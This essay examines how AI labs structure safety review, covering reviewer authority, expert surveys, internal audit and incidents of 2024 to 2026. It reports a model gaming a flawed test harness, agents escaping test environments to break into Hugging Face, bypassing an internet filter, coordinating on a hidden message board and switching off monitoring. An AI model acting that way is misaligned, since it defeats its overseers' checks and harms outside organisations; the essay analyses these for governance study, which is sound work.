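Some AI labs give engineers and researchers the same title, "member of technical staff". Fortune (2023) listed it for two early employees of xAI, one of whom had held the same title at OpenAI. Some of their colleagues had come from Google and Google DeepMind, where their titles were "research scientist" and "research engineer". A shared title may make it easier for people to move between the two kinds of work, and may avoid ranking one above the other. But outsiders can't tell from it how many of a lab's staff do each.

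The two kinds of work overlap as an idea moves from small experiments to a large training run. French-Owen says the experiments involve adjusting the data mix as much as the algorithm, while much of the work in a large run is finding unexpected faults in a huge network of computers.

OpenAI cofounder Greg Brockman has said that engineers and researchers often approach a project differently and can clash over how to carry it out. He wants engineers to show "technical humility", which means listening first and assuming that they may be missing something. According to *OpenAI cofounder Greg Brockman says engineers need this one trait to succeed*, long debates once stalled an engineering team. Brockman offered to suggest ideas and have a researcher reject most of them, and the team would then go ahead with the one left.

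This procedure is likely to produce a decision because one person proposes, the other can refuse, and neither has to win an argument. It also uses what each of them knows, since an engineer can judge what is practical to build and a researcher can judge what would spoil the research. But how well it works may depend on who proposes. A founder can have four out of five ideas rejected without harming his career, while a new engineer might stop making suggestions. This is also Brockman's account, and the researcher might describe it differently.

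Brockman has credited OpenAI's breakthroughs in the video game *Dota* to combining software engineering and machine-learning skills, which led him to learn both. Speakers from OpenAI said at a careers event that the company recruits for curiosity, humility and concern for safety. Because they were addressing potential applicants, their account is better evidence of the company's aims than of how its staff behave.

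No study seems to have measured whether pairing engineers with researchers makes an AI lab's models safer. The Harvard experiment on medical imaging didn't involve AI labs or measure safety.

### A broken test that looks like progress

An invented example shows why the pairing might matter. A lab is training a model to write software, using reinforcement learning on 1,000 programming tasks. The model tries to fix a bug and gets a reward if the fix passes an automated test. Lena, a researcher, changes the training method, and within a week the model's success rate rises from 40% to 55%.

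That same week Tomas, an engineer, moved 300 of the tasks to a faster testing program, which has a flaw that makes it stop any test that takes too long and record a pass. The model happened to write code that makes tests hang, and because that code was rewarded, the model has learned to write more of it.

| Tasks | Passes before | Passes after |
|---|---|---|
| 700 on the old testing program | 280 (40%) | 280 (40%) |
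| 300 moved to the new program | 120 (40%) | 270 (90%) |
| All 1,000 | 400 (40%) | 550 (55%) |

Lena knows her method should mainly help with long, difficult tasks, so she would be suspicious if she saw that most of the gain came from short ones. But she doesn't know that Tomas changed the testing program. Tomas knows which tasks he moved and can see how many tests hit the time limit, but he doesn't know what success rate to expect. If they talk, they can compare the two groups of tasks and find the problem in a few minutes, then confirm it by rerunning the 300 tasks on the old program.

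If Petra, the invented safety reviewer, saw only the 55%, she might demand protections that the model's real ability doesn't justify, which could lead to a false stop. She might also miss that the model has learned to defeat a check on its work, which could be dangerous elsewhere. The opposite flaw, a program that marks correct answers wrong, would make a capable model look weak and could lead to a false approval.

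Lena and Tomas might miss the flaw even if they were paired. Lena wants her method to work and Tomas is proud of his faster program, so neither has much reason to question a good result. If another team had written its own testing program, someone could run the model on it and see the apparent gain disappear. The half a dozen duplicate libraries that French-Owen complained about could provide such a check, but only if people compared their results.

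### Responsibility without authority

The most systematic accounts from reviewers predate today's safety frameworks and come mainly from people who worked on fairness, privacy and other harms of ordinary AI products rather than on catastrophic risks.

Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people from 19 organisations in late 2019 for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020). They found many of the interviewees through other participants' recommendations. Eleven of the 26 did responsible AI work as volunteers on top of their official jobs, and 14 worked alone. The problem participants reported most often was uncertainty about who was responsible for what. One data scientist who had raised ethical concerns said that more senior people made the decisions and weren't open to scrutiny.

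Rakova and colleagues also held a workshop at a machine-learning conference, where 13 small groups discussed a typical company. Several groups wanted people at many levels, from individual employees to board members, to have a veto that nobody could overrule. Participants chose to attend because the subject interested them, so their support for a veto is unsurprising. They also didn't have to work out how many harmless products it would stop.

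For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25, most of them current or former ethics workers at technology companies. Product teams were usually friendly to these workers and often asked for their help, but only when a launch was close. The ethics workers lacked the authority to require changes, so they had to persuade people. Some avoided words like "fairness" and offered to make the product better instead. An intern at a company that made its money from keeping users engaged was told to find proof that the company would lose more by leaving a problem alone than by fixing it, but he never saw anyone find such proof while he was there.

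This reliance on persuasion also affected which products got attention. Ethics workers spent more time with teams that welcomed them and sometimes gave up on teams that were indifferent or annoyed. If careless teams are also less welcoming, the products that most need a review are the least likely to get one. Requiring a review of every model would avoid this, even if the reviewer could only give advice.

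Frequent reorganisations made persuasion harder by breaking up working relationships. The same intern had three bosses in three months. Another worker, whom Ali and colleagues call Dave, left his company partly because he expected to have to expose any serious problem himself, without protection or enough seniority.

Both studies mostly give the reviewers' side. Ali and colleagues did interview a director, who said he had never needed his company's fairness team and that small teams couldn't audit every product. His point about team size is reasonable, although outside researchers had publicly criticised his company's algorithms for racial bias. Neither study checked whether the advice managers ignored was right. Many people refused to talk to Ali and colleagues because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice, and their experiences may have been better or worse than those of the people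 interviewed.

Ali and colleagues cite a survey of algorithm auditors in which 80% had made recommendations that nobody carried out. That supports the interviews, but the 80% would include an auditor who made fifty recommendations and saw all but one carried out.

Some of these complaints are out of date at the largest labs. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has an official role in release decisions, so its members don't depend on a sympathetic product manager to include them. But the group can't stop a release, so the complaint about authority still applies.

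### What experts recommended in 2023

Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, asked experts what labs should do. They invited 92 people from AI labs, universities, non-profits and other organisations, and 51 (55.4%) replied between 26 April and 8 May 2023. Twenty-five of the respondents worked at AI labs. Respondents rated 50 statements, some of them optional.

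| Labs should have | Agreed | Disagreed | Didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| An internal audit team that reports to the board | 44 of 51 (86.3%) | 3 | 0 |
| At least two people making each critical decision | 32 of 38 (84.2%) | 1 | 3 |
| A board risk committee | 30 of 37 (81.1%) | 2 | 4 |
| A chief risk officer | 30 of 38 (78.9%) | 1 | 4 |

These figures show less support than they seem to, because respondents agreed with almost everything. Average agreement across all 50 statements was 85.2%, slightly higher than for the risk committee and the risk officer. Schuett and colleagues suspect that people agreed so often because the statements were abstract. The statement about the chief risk officer didn't mention stop authority, and it is easy to support such a role when nobody has specified whether the officer can delay a launch.

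Of the 51 respondents, 47 agreed with the statement that labs should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. On a scale from −2 to 2, lab staff gave it an average of 1.4 and other respondents gave it 1.9, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The statement didn't specify who should order the pause.

The survey records opinions from 2023, when public information suggested that none of the labs had a chief risk officer, a board risk committee or an internal audit team. The researchers chose the experts partly from people they knew, and didn't ask them for their reasons. The results therefore show that specialists supported these structures, but not that the structures work.

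### Safety staff inside development teams

A lab can place safety staff within its development teams or keep them in a separate group. OpenAI, for example, merged its safety and research organisations.

The interviews give good reasons for putting safety staff inside product teams. Ali and colleagues heard that consultation worked well when a product was still an idea, because the team could easily change direction. A safety engineer who works beside Lena and Tomas will hear about the new testing program the week it arrives. At a company where a few people start projects without permission and launch them within two months, a separate safety group may not learn about a project until its main decisions are final.

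A common concern is that people who work closely with a team start deferring to it. Staff inside product teams told Rakova and colleagues that they often had to describe their work in terms of the team's own metrics, such as clicks or new users, which may have had nothing to do with the harm they were trying to prevent. Ali and colleagues interviewed a woman who had to ask engineers for help without taking up too much of their time. Someone who depends on engineers' help has a reason to let small problems pass, and may even come to believe they are harmless, as research by Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman on conflicts of interest suggests.

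Both arguments can be right, so which reviewer tells the lab's leaders about more flaws depends on how much more a reviewer learns inside the team and how much more she lets pass. Suppose a separate reviewer finds 50% of serious flaws and reports them all, while a reviewer inside the team finds 80% but reports only 60% of those. The leaders then learn of 48% of the flaws from the reviewer inside the team, who would have to report at least 62.5% of what she found to match the separate reviewer. Nobody seems to have measured what share of flaws reviewers find at an AI lab, or what share of those they report.

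The lab could also use both safety engineers inside the team and a separate reviewer. The engineers would help design the model and log every test result and worry, and the reviewer would read the log and judge the release. If the engineers recorded all the flaws they found, the reviewer could learn about 80% of them without depending on the team for her bonus. But developers who know that an outsider will read the log may tell the engineers less, and the engineers may leave out worries that they expect to resolve.

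Moving safety engineers to a new team every six months or so would limit how attached they become, but they would lose the relationships and detailed knowledge that make them useful. It might be better to leave them where they are and have someone outside the team decide their pay and promotion. They would still like their colleagues and want the model to succeed, so the lab would still need the separate reviewer.

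## Reorganisations, incidents and stopped releases at AI labs, 2024 to 2026

From 2024 to 2026, AI labs reorganised their safety staff several times. They also released models they regretted, lost control of agents during tests and held some models back. A single event can show who knew about a problem, who could have acted and what they did, but not how often a structure works.

### Testers' doubts about GPT-4o

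On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong.

Before the launch, OpenAI had good scores from its automated tests, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, so the testers couldn't measure what concerned them. The company launched the model because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

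The user trial was a poor way to settle the disagreement, since people tend to like flattery and their approval helped to hide the fault. OpenAI had also started training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it thought these had weakened the part of the training that kept flattery in check.

The testers could only advise. A veto would have let them stop the update, but a tester with a vague worry will often be wrong. Suppose testers feel uneasy about ten of a lab's fifty updates in a year, and two of those ten are bad. Blocking all ten would hold back eight harmless updates to catch the two bad ones, which is probably worthwhile if each delay lasts only a week while the testers work out what bothers them.

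OpenAI changed its standard for launching models but not its reporting lines. It promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when it can't measure them well and user trials look good. Testers no longer need numbers to support their concerns, but someone else still decides whether those concerns are serious enough.

### Fewer human reviewers at Meta

In May 2025, NPR reported, citing internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Human reviewers had previously examined new features of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp before release. Under the new process, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision from an AI system, with a list of requirements to meet before launch. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and keeping human experts for new or complex ones.

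How many dangerous changes the reviewers see depends on how well the questionnaire identifies them. Suppose 20 of 1,000 changes are dangerous and people review only 100 of the 1,000. If the questionnaire identifies the dangerous changes perfectly, the reviewers will see all 20, and the same number of reviewers could spend ten times as long on each change as before. If it works no better than chance, they will see only about two.

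A product team won't mention a danger it doesn't notice, and may play one down if it is in a hurry. The human reviewers could therefore keep full authority over the changes they see while the teams they are supposed to check influence which changes reach them. Meta could measure the problem by having people review a random sample of the changes the AI system approved, much as an agency in Gujarat repeated a sample of pollution measurements.

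NPR's report described a plan, so it is not evidence that more harmful features passed review. Most of the reviews covered product features rather than new AI models, although the documents showed that Meta was also considering automating AI safety reviews.

### OpenAI puts safety under research

Quartz reported that OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in 2024, after both its leaders had resigned. The team studied how to control AI much smarter than people. In February 2026, OpenAI dissolved Mission Alignment, a later team that Gizmodo describes as Superalignment's apparent successor.

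That July, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain replaced him in the interim. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, counted this as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

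Chen's memo referred to faster release cycles and coordination problems, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). These are sensible reasons for a merger, since a separate safety group may learn about a project too late to change it.

But Glaese now has to weigh research delays against safety concerns herself. NASA's shuttle managers had the same problem when they controlled both the launch schedule and the waivers. Unlike them, Glaese had been head of alignment, the work of making models behave as their developers intend, so she may understand safety concerns better than most research managers would. OpenAI could lose that advantage when she changes jobs, because it comes from her experience rather than the structure.

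After the merger, the chief executive still formally decides on releases, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group. The merger may have had more effect on the evidence they receive. Heidecke's work had included OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities, and a research leader now oversees the people who took over that work.

OpenAI also lost several experienced people around this time. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Heidecke, the former head of mission alignment Joshua Achiam, the former safety team leader Sandhini Agarwal and the head of ethics Chloé Bakalar, who had been there for less than a year. Their departures don't show that they objected to the merger, since executives in other parts of the company were also leaving as OpenAI prepared to go public. But a new reviewer would have had fewer senior colleagues to ask how OpenAI had handled similar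 problems.

### Does OpenAI still have a preparedness team?

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. It still had its own head when Mark Chen announced the merger, as the journalist Jackson Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. In August, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July.

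OpenAI told Constantin that it had not. A spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI that improves itself, all reporting to Jain. The *Financial Times* did not withdraw its report. Nobody appears to have lost a job, and the two accounts mostly agree that senior staff in existing teams are each responsible for one subject. They differ on whether those people still form a team.

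Constantin's main concern is that no single team now sees all the risks. For example, three subject leaders might each be allowed to accept up to a 2% chance that a model will cause a serious accident in their area. If all three accept the maximum and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one accident is nearly 6%. Two leaders could also both miss a danger that spans their subjects, such as an agent that breaks into a biology laboratory's computers. Jain or the Safety Advisory Group could add up the risks, but only if the leaders estimate them in ways that are easy to combine.

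The new arrangement also has an advantage, because a cybersecurity specialist who works with other cybersecurity researchers will probably know more about the latest attacks than one in a small general team. OpenAI could keep this advantage by leaving the specialists where they are and making one person responsible for a written judgement of each model's total risk.

### What OpenAI noticed before the Hugging Face attack

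On the weekend of 11 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents inside an isolated test environment. On 26 August, it published a 37-page technical report on the incident. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the report found that OpenAI had missed several warning signs or failed to act on them.

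The dates below come from OpenAI, The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, CyberScoop and Tom's Hardware.

| Date in 2026 | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team noticed that models under test were reaching the open internet | Testing continued |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged activity, which OpenAI traced to agents using an improvised message board | OpenAI let the run continue |
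| 4 July | The agents' activity crashed a server that supplied software packages | OpenAI took the server offline, opened a security incident the next day and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced an attack by AI agents without knowing whose they were | OpenAI identified its own models publicly on 21 July |

None of these accounts describes anyone at OpenAI asking to stop the tests and being refused. In that respect the incident differs from the Challenger launch, where managers overruled engineers who objected. It is closer to NASA's failure to classify the foam loss of October 2002 as an anomaly. OpenAI's staff evidently could interrupt the work, because they took the server offline in July, but they don't seem to have realised in May or June that they should.

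The response in July suggests that OpenAI treated the agents' behaviour as a fault in its computers. The security team blocked a route the agents had used to gain extra privileges, removed exposed passwords and keys, and later rebuilt the server. The repair wiped the agents' message board, but a new one appeared. A security engineer has good reason to close a hole quickly and get colleagues working again, but somebody also had to investigate why the agents kept looking for holes.

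Training partly explains the break-ins. OpenAI found that it had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their own environment, so a researcher who knew how the rewards worked might have expected them to do it again. The researchers could see what the agents were gaining from the break-ins that the security engineers observed. This is good evidence that the two groups should work closely together, although OpenAI wrote its report with hindsight and the connection may have been much less obvious in June.

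Warnings that are weak on their own can be strong in combination. Suppose a lab starts out thinking there is a 2% chance that its agents are repeatedly escaping, and that each of three odd events is five times as likely if they are escaping as if they aren't. Someone who sees one event should raise her estimate to about 9%, which might not justify stopping an expensive test, so three teams that each saw one event could all reasonably carry on. Someone who sees all three should raise it to about 72%, provided the events aren't otherwise connected.

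OpenAI has since accepted that the early signs "could have triggered an earlier response", as quoted in ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) found serious gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and governance. The security specialists it consulted thought the report left open which controls and governance structures the industry should adopt.

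The July merger can't explain the missed warnings. News of it came out on 10 July, the day before the attack began and after the warnings of May, June and early July. The reported end of the Preparedness team came later still. But the incident isn't good evidence against a separate safety organisation, because OpenAI had put safety under a research leader once before.

After the attack, OpenAI investigated itself with outside advisers, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversaw the investigation, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026). It is unclear whether the committee had heard about the escapes in May, when it could have demanded a report on them.

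### Training pauses and a model held back

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August. It paused more in September, after an agent in a training run got past an internet filter and consulted an outside chatbot. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI stopped that run and said it would also pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they had access to tools.

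Later that month the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to the tasks and systems it was allowed to work on. By then the safety teams had been reporting to Glaese for more than two months.

A lab that has merged safety with research can therefore still stop a valuable release. This counts against the simple claim that reviewers must sit in a separate organisation to be heard. The merger might even have helped, if working more closely with researchers let safety staff find the problem sooner.

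OpenAI announced its pauses in the company's name, and no public account seems to identify who decided to delay GPT-6.1 Astra. What other labs can learn from the delay depends on who made that decision. If the Safety Advisory Group recommended the delay and the chief executive agreed, the advisory system worked. If the chief executive decided before the group had met, the delay depended on his own caution. If the board overruled him, the delay was the strongest evidence so far that the board has real power.

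OpenAI also had unusually strong reasons to be careful. Its agents had attacked another company in July, officials and journalists were watching it, and it was preparing to sell shares. Without these pressures, the same structure might produce a different decision.

The model's fault was also bad for customers, since a business doesn't want an agent that enters systems without permission. Caution therefore served the lab's commercial interest. It would be a harder test of the reviewers' independence if a model did exactly what every customer asked and reviewers wanted to delay it because some customers might be criminals.

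Anthropic, which has a different structure, had similar trouble. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. A month later it wrote that it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer and a safety framework that Stelling and colleagues rated highest of twelve. These did not prevent the break-ins, but they may have influenced how Anthropic responded.

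Meta also admitted that its AI had acted without authorisation. ITPro (*OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*) attributes misconfigurations behind incidents at all three companies to the same outside testing firm. If that is right, comparing the labs' organisation charts would miss an important shared cause. Each lab would have needed someone to check the firm's work, whoever that person reported to.

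### The dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety, around the end of September. The *Wall Street Journal* first reported the dismissals on 1 October. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an outside research organisation that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident. Wang had helped lead the work on safety cases.

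OpenAI first said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". On 9 October it added that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It also told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). OpenAI gave no specific reasons in public and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

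The researchers gave their side in an open letter, Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and in posts on social media:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him, but did not put in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. He says that talking to METR was his job, and that he tried to follow OpenAI's policies while the company was still working them out.
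- Wang says OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's e-mail. The company had given her access for recruiting, and the IT department did not remove it when she asked. She says she opened a sensitive message by accident, told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove the access.
- Balesni was working with people at other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. He says that board members and senior executives knew about this work, that he checked with his managers and that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

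All three deny giving *The Information* the material for an article about supposed new model designs that would be harder to monitor. They argue that it damaged their own attempts to get labs to agree on limits. They also mention a rumour about a memo to the board, which they say OpenAI never raised with them.

The two sides disagree most directly about whether the rules were clear. OpenAI could settle part of this by publishing the policy on outside contacts that applied during the investigation. If that policy plainly prohibited what Korbak did, his good intentions would be a weak defence. If OpenAI wrote the rule afterwards, or applied it to him but not to colleagues who had done the same, the dismissal would look much worse.

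OpenAI has a legitimate interest in punishing real breaches of confidentiality, including some by safety staff. Safety reviewers need to see unreleased models, security flaws and private messages. If a lab couldn't discipline reviewers for leaking this material, it would probably show them less, and they would miss more problems.

Dismissals can frighten staff even if the company was right to make them. An engineer who doesn't know why three colleagues lost their jobs has to guess which conversations might put her own job at risk. Wang said the message to staff was that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be next. OpenAI's staff had been willing to speak up before this. The letter mentions a petition to pace AI development that 394 of them had signed. OpenAI could measure whether staff became quieter afterwards by counting the concerns they raised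 each month.

Korbak says the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him. The head of safety reported to Glaese, who was also responsible for research. The usual protection for internal auditors would not have helped Korbak, because it covers the head of audit, not junior staff. To protect people in his position, a lab could require a board committee to approve the dismissal of anyone who is helping an outside investigation. The committee would have to see the evidence quickly, or an employee who really was leaking secrets could keep leaking them for weeks.

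Korbak and colleagues addressed the letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside assessors work inside the company, to avoid developments that make models harder to monitor, and to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. They feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR. This has not happened, as OpenAI signed an agreement with METR and three other assessors in November.

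### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he blames an internal culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety and accountability. He makes his allegations "based on information and belief", meaning the state believes them but has yet to prove them.

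Bonta alleges that OpenAI:

- tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known kinds of weakness and too little oversight;
- ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face reported the attack;
- broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards;
- obstructed his investigation by handing over mostly public information and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages.

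He also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In one case, a swarm of agents gained administrator access to critical systems inside OpenAI. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026. IBTimes UK also notes that OpenAI reported the 80 cases itself, and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

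A high number of reported cases can mean that a company is careless, that it reports problems honestly, as Gujarat's reformed auditors did, or that it defines loss of control broadly. The count may also miss cases, because agents can interfere with monitoring. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring.

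According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified. He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from its instructions or goals. He added that it had cooperated constructively with the attorney general and would continue to do so.

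The incidents at Anthropic and Meta support Pusateri's point that the problem is widespread, but they aren't evidence against the allegation that OpenAI ignored its own warnings or misled the public. A company's failure to prepare for a danger can be harder to excuse when the danger is common, and OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for years.

Bonta is trying to win a case, so he is not a neutral investigator. But California has a financial reason to be gentle with AI companies. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the state attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus.

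The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits it made from misconduct. It also asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000, though it could count violations differently. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would matter far more. Such an order could also apply to the board that is supposed to oversee the company's safety decisions, because that board belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, one of the defendants.

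No court had ruled on the claims when the state filed its suit. Bonta would need more than the missed warnings to show that culture caused the attack, because a careful company with poor communication between teams could have missed them too. Messages showing that someone wanted to stop the tests in June, and that a manager refused because of the schedule, would be much stronger evidence. The state can demand internal messages as the case proceeds, and these might also show who at OpenAI saw each warning and whether that person had the authority to act.

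## Internal audit and outside assessors

It is still unclear whether OpenAI's board knew in May 2026 that agents under test were reaching the open internet. A board learns most of what it knows about a company from the managers it oversees, who may have missed a problem or prefer not to mention it. Directors can get a second source of information from internal auditors, who work for the company but report to the board, and from outside assessors.

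### The case for an audit team

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) uses "internal audit" to mean a permanent team that examines whether the company's way of managing risk works. Most people in AI use the term more broadly, and researchers who test their own lab's model might call that an internal audit. If a lab tested whether a model could help someone build a weapon, Schuett's team would check whether the tests could have detected that ability and whether anyone acted on the results, but it wouldn't run the tests itself.

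Schuett argues that AI risk is difficult to manage because dangerous abilities can appear unpredictably and go unnoticed, a lab can't easily prevent harm once it has released a model, and models spread quickly. A lab therefore depends heavily on its own procedures, and he thinks labs don't seem to follow best practice in risk governance. Auditors could find the procedures that don't work and give the board a more accurate picture of the risk.

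Auditors could also hear from whistleblowers. Suppose an engineer thinks her managers are treating escaped agents as a minor network fault. She could tell the auditors, who wouldn't need her managers' permission to read the logs.

Schuett cites studies from other industries that associate internal audit with stronger controls, less fraud and better financial performance. These studies have the same weakness as those of bank risk officers, because well-run companies may simply hire better auditors.

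He acknowledges three limits, the most obvious being that an audit takes staff away from other work. An audit that takes two days from each of 30 people uses only 60 working days, but the lab may need those same 30 people for a launch.

Senior management can also capture the auditors. An auditor who hopes to become a manager at the lab has a reason to write lenient reports, even if nobody can fire her for a harsh one. Captured auditors may be worse than no auditors, because directors who receive a reassuring report every year will probably ask fewer questions.

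The third limit is skill. An auditor trained in accounting can confirm that someone signed a test report, but may not notice that the test was useless. People who could notice are scarce, and most of them could earn more by building models.

### What to audit, who does it and how often

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) presents internal audit as a set of design choices. It compares audits of the model, of the systems around it and of the lab's governance. The example questions in the table are invented, and the ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements.

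| Subject of the audit | Example question | How fast the result goes out of date | Cost | Disruption to releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Do the filters still block harmful requests when someone tries hard to get round them? | Fast | High | High |
| Surrounding systems | Would the monitors notice an agent that left its test environment? | Moderately fast | Medium | Medium |
| Governance | Did the right person approve the release, with the right information? | Slowly | Low | Low |

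A model audit examines the danger most directly, but new ways to trick a model can make the result worthless within weeks. It also doesn't protect against theft of the weights. Auditing the surrounding systems shows whether controls work in everyday use, not just in a test. Gomez and colleagues think combining all three gives the best protection, though it costs the most.

Rating governance as slow to change may be optimistic. An audit of OpenAI's governance from June 2026 would have been out of date by the end of the year. In the second half of that year, the company put its safety teams under a research leader, issued new rules in August and September for pausing training, and announced a new series of safety reviews in November.

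The lab also has to choose between auditors on its own staff and an outside firm. Staff auditors can keep secrets safer because fewer people learn them, but they are less independent because their careers depend on the company. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixture, in which the lab employs a head of audit who brings in outside specialists. The head can see the most sensitive material, while each specialist sees what she needs for her part of the work.

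Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so a yearly audit would cover three or four releases. If a lab starts skipping a safety check at a random point in the year, the next audit will begin six months later on average if audits are yearly, or about six weeks later if they are quarterly. But quarterly audits would interrupt the same engineers four times as often, so Gomez and colleagues suggest auditing different subjects at different intervals.

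The last choice is what auditors may see. Their access could be limited to policies and organisation charts, extend to internal reports, interviews and incident records, or also include code, logs and test results. More access makes findings more reliable but leaks more harmful. A lab could reduce the risk of leaks by having auditors read sensitive material in a controlled environment, called a "clean room", or by limiting how long they have access and how much they can retrieve at a time.

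### An audit of three releases

Suppose Petra reviews every model at a lab. Under the lab's release rule, she must receive all the test results at least five days before the decision and must write a recommendation. The chief executive must then decide in writing, and the lab may release only the version Petra examined. Ruth, the head of audit, wants to know whether the lab followed the rule for its last three releases.

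She begins with the records of the system that delivers models to customers. If she took a list of releases from the development team, she would miss any release that the team had forgotten or hidden. She then collects the test results, Petra's recommendations, the chief executive's decisions and each file's history, which shows when someone created or changed it. She also interviews Petra and the engineers who prepared the releases.

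| Requirement | January | May | September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petra had the results five days before the decision | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| She wrote a recommendation before the decision | Yes | No | Yes |
| The chief executive decided in writing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The lab released the version she had examined | Yes | Yes | No |

In May, Petra wrote her recommendation two days after the first customers got the model. She and the chief executive both say she had already approved it by phone. That may well be true, but the lab still broke its rule, and if the model had caused harm, nobody could have proved what she advised.

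The September paperwork is perfect, but Ruth compares the digital fingerprints of the weights Petra tested and the weights customers received. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone changes the file. The fingerprints don't match because the developers had retrained the model in the final week to fix a fault, a change they thought was too small to mention.

If Ruth had seen only policies and signed forms, she would have passed the September release. Governance audits are cheap partly because auditors can do much of the work without technical information, but an audit without it can miss the most serious breach.

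Ruth shows her draft to the chief executive and the head of research so they can correct mistakes. She sends the final report to the board's audit committee. The committee might require the delivery system to reject any version whose fingerprint doesn't appear in Petra's recommendation. It might also set a date for the change and have Ruth check it afterwards. Ruth has no opinion on whether the September model is dangerous and no power to withdraw it. Petra would have to test the new version, and the chief executive or the board would have to act on what she found.

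Ruth can check all the major releases, but probably not every small update. Suppose the lab made 50 small updates that year and broke its rule for five of them. If she examined 15 at random, she would have about an 85% chance of finding at least one of the five.

If the lab's rule had been vague, Ruth might have found no breach, but she could still have told the board that nobody could check whether the lab was following it.

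Labs did not appear to be doing audits like Ruth's when Gomez and colleagues looked in December 2025. Labs had outside groups test their models for particular abilities, such as hacking, and obtained standard security certificates. But the researchers found little evidence that anyone was checking a lab's overall governance or whether it complied with its own safety framework. A lab could have set up an audit team since then without announcing it.

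### Protecting reviewers like central bankers

Ruth's reporting line protects her, but it does little for Petra, whose bonus still depends on the head of research. In *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, Caputo (2024) proposes protecting safety reviewers the way US law protects the leaders of some government agencies.

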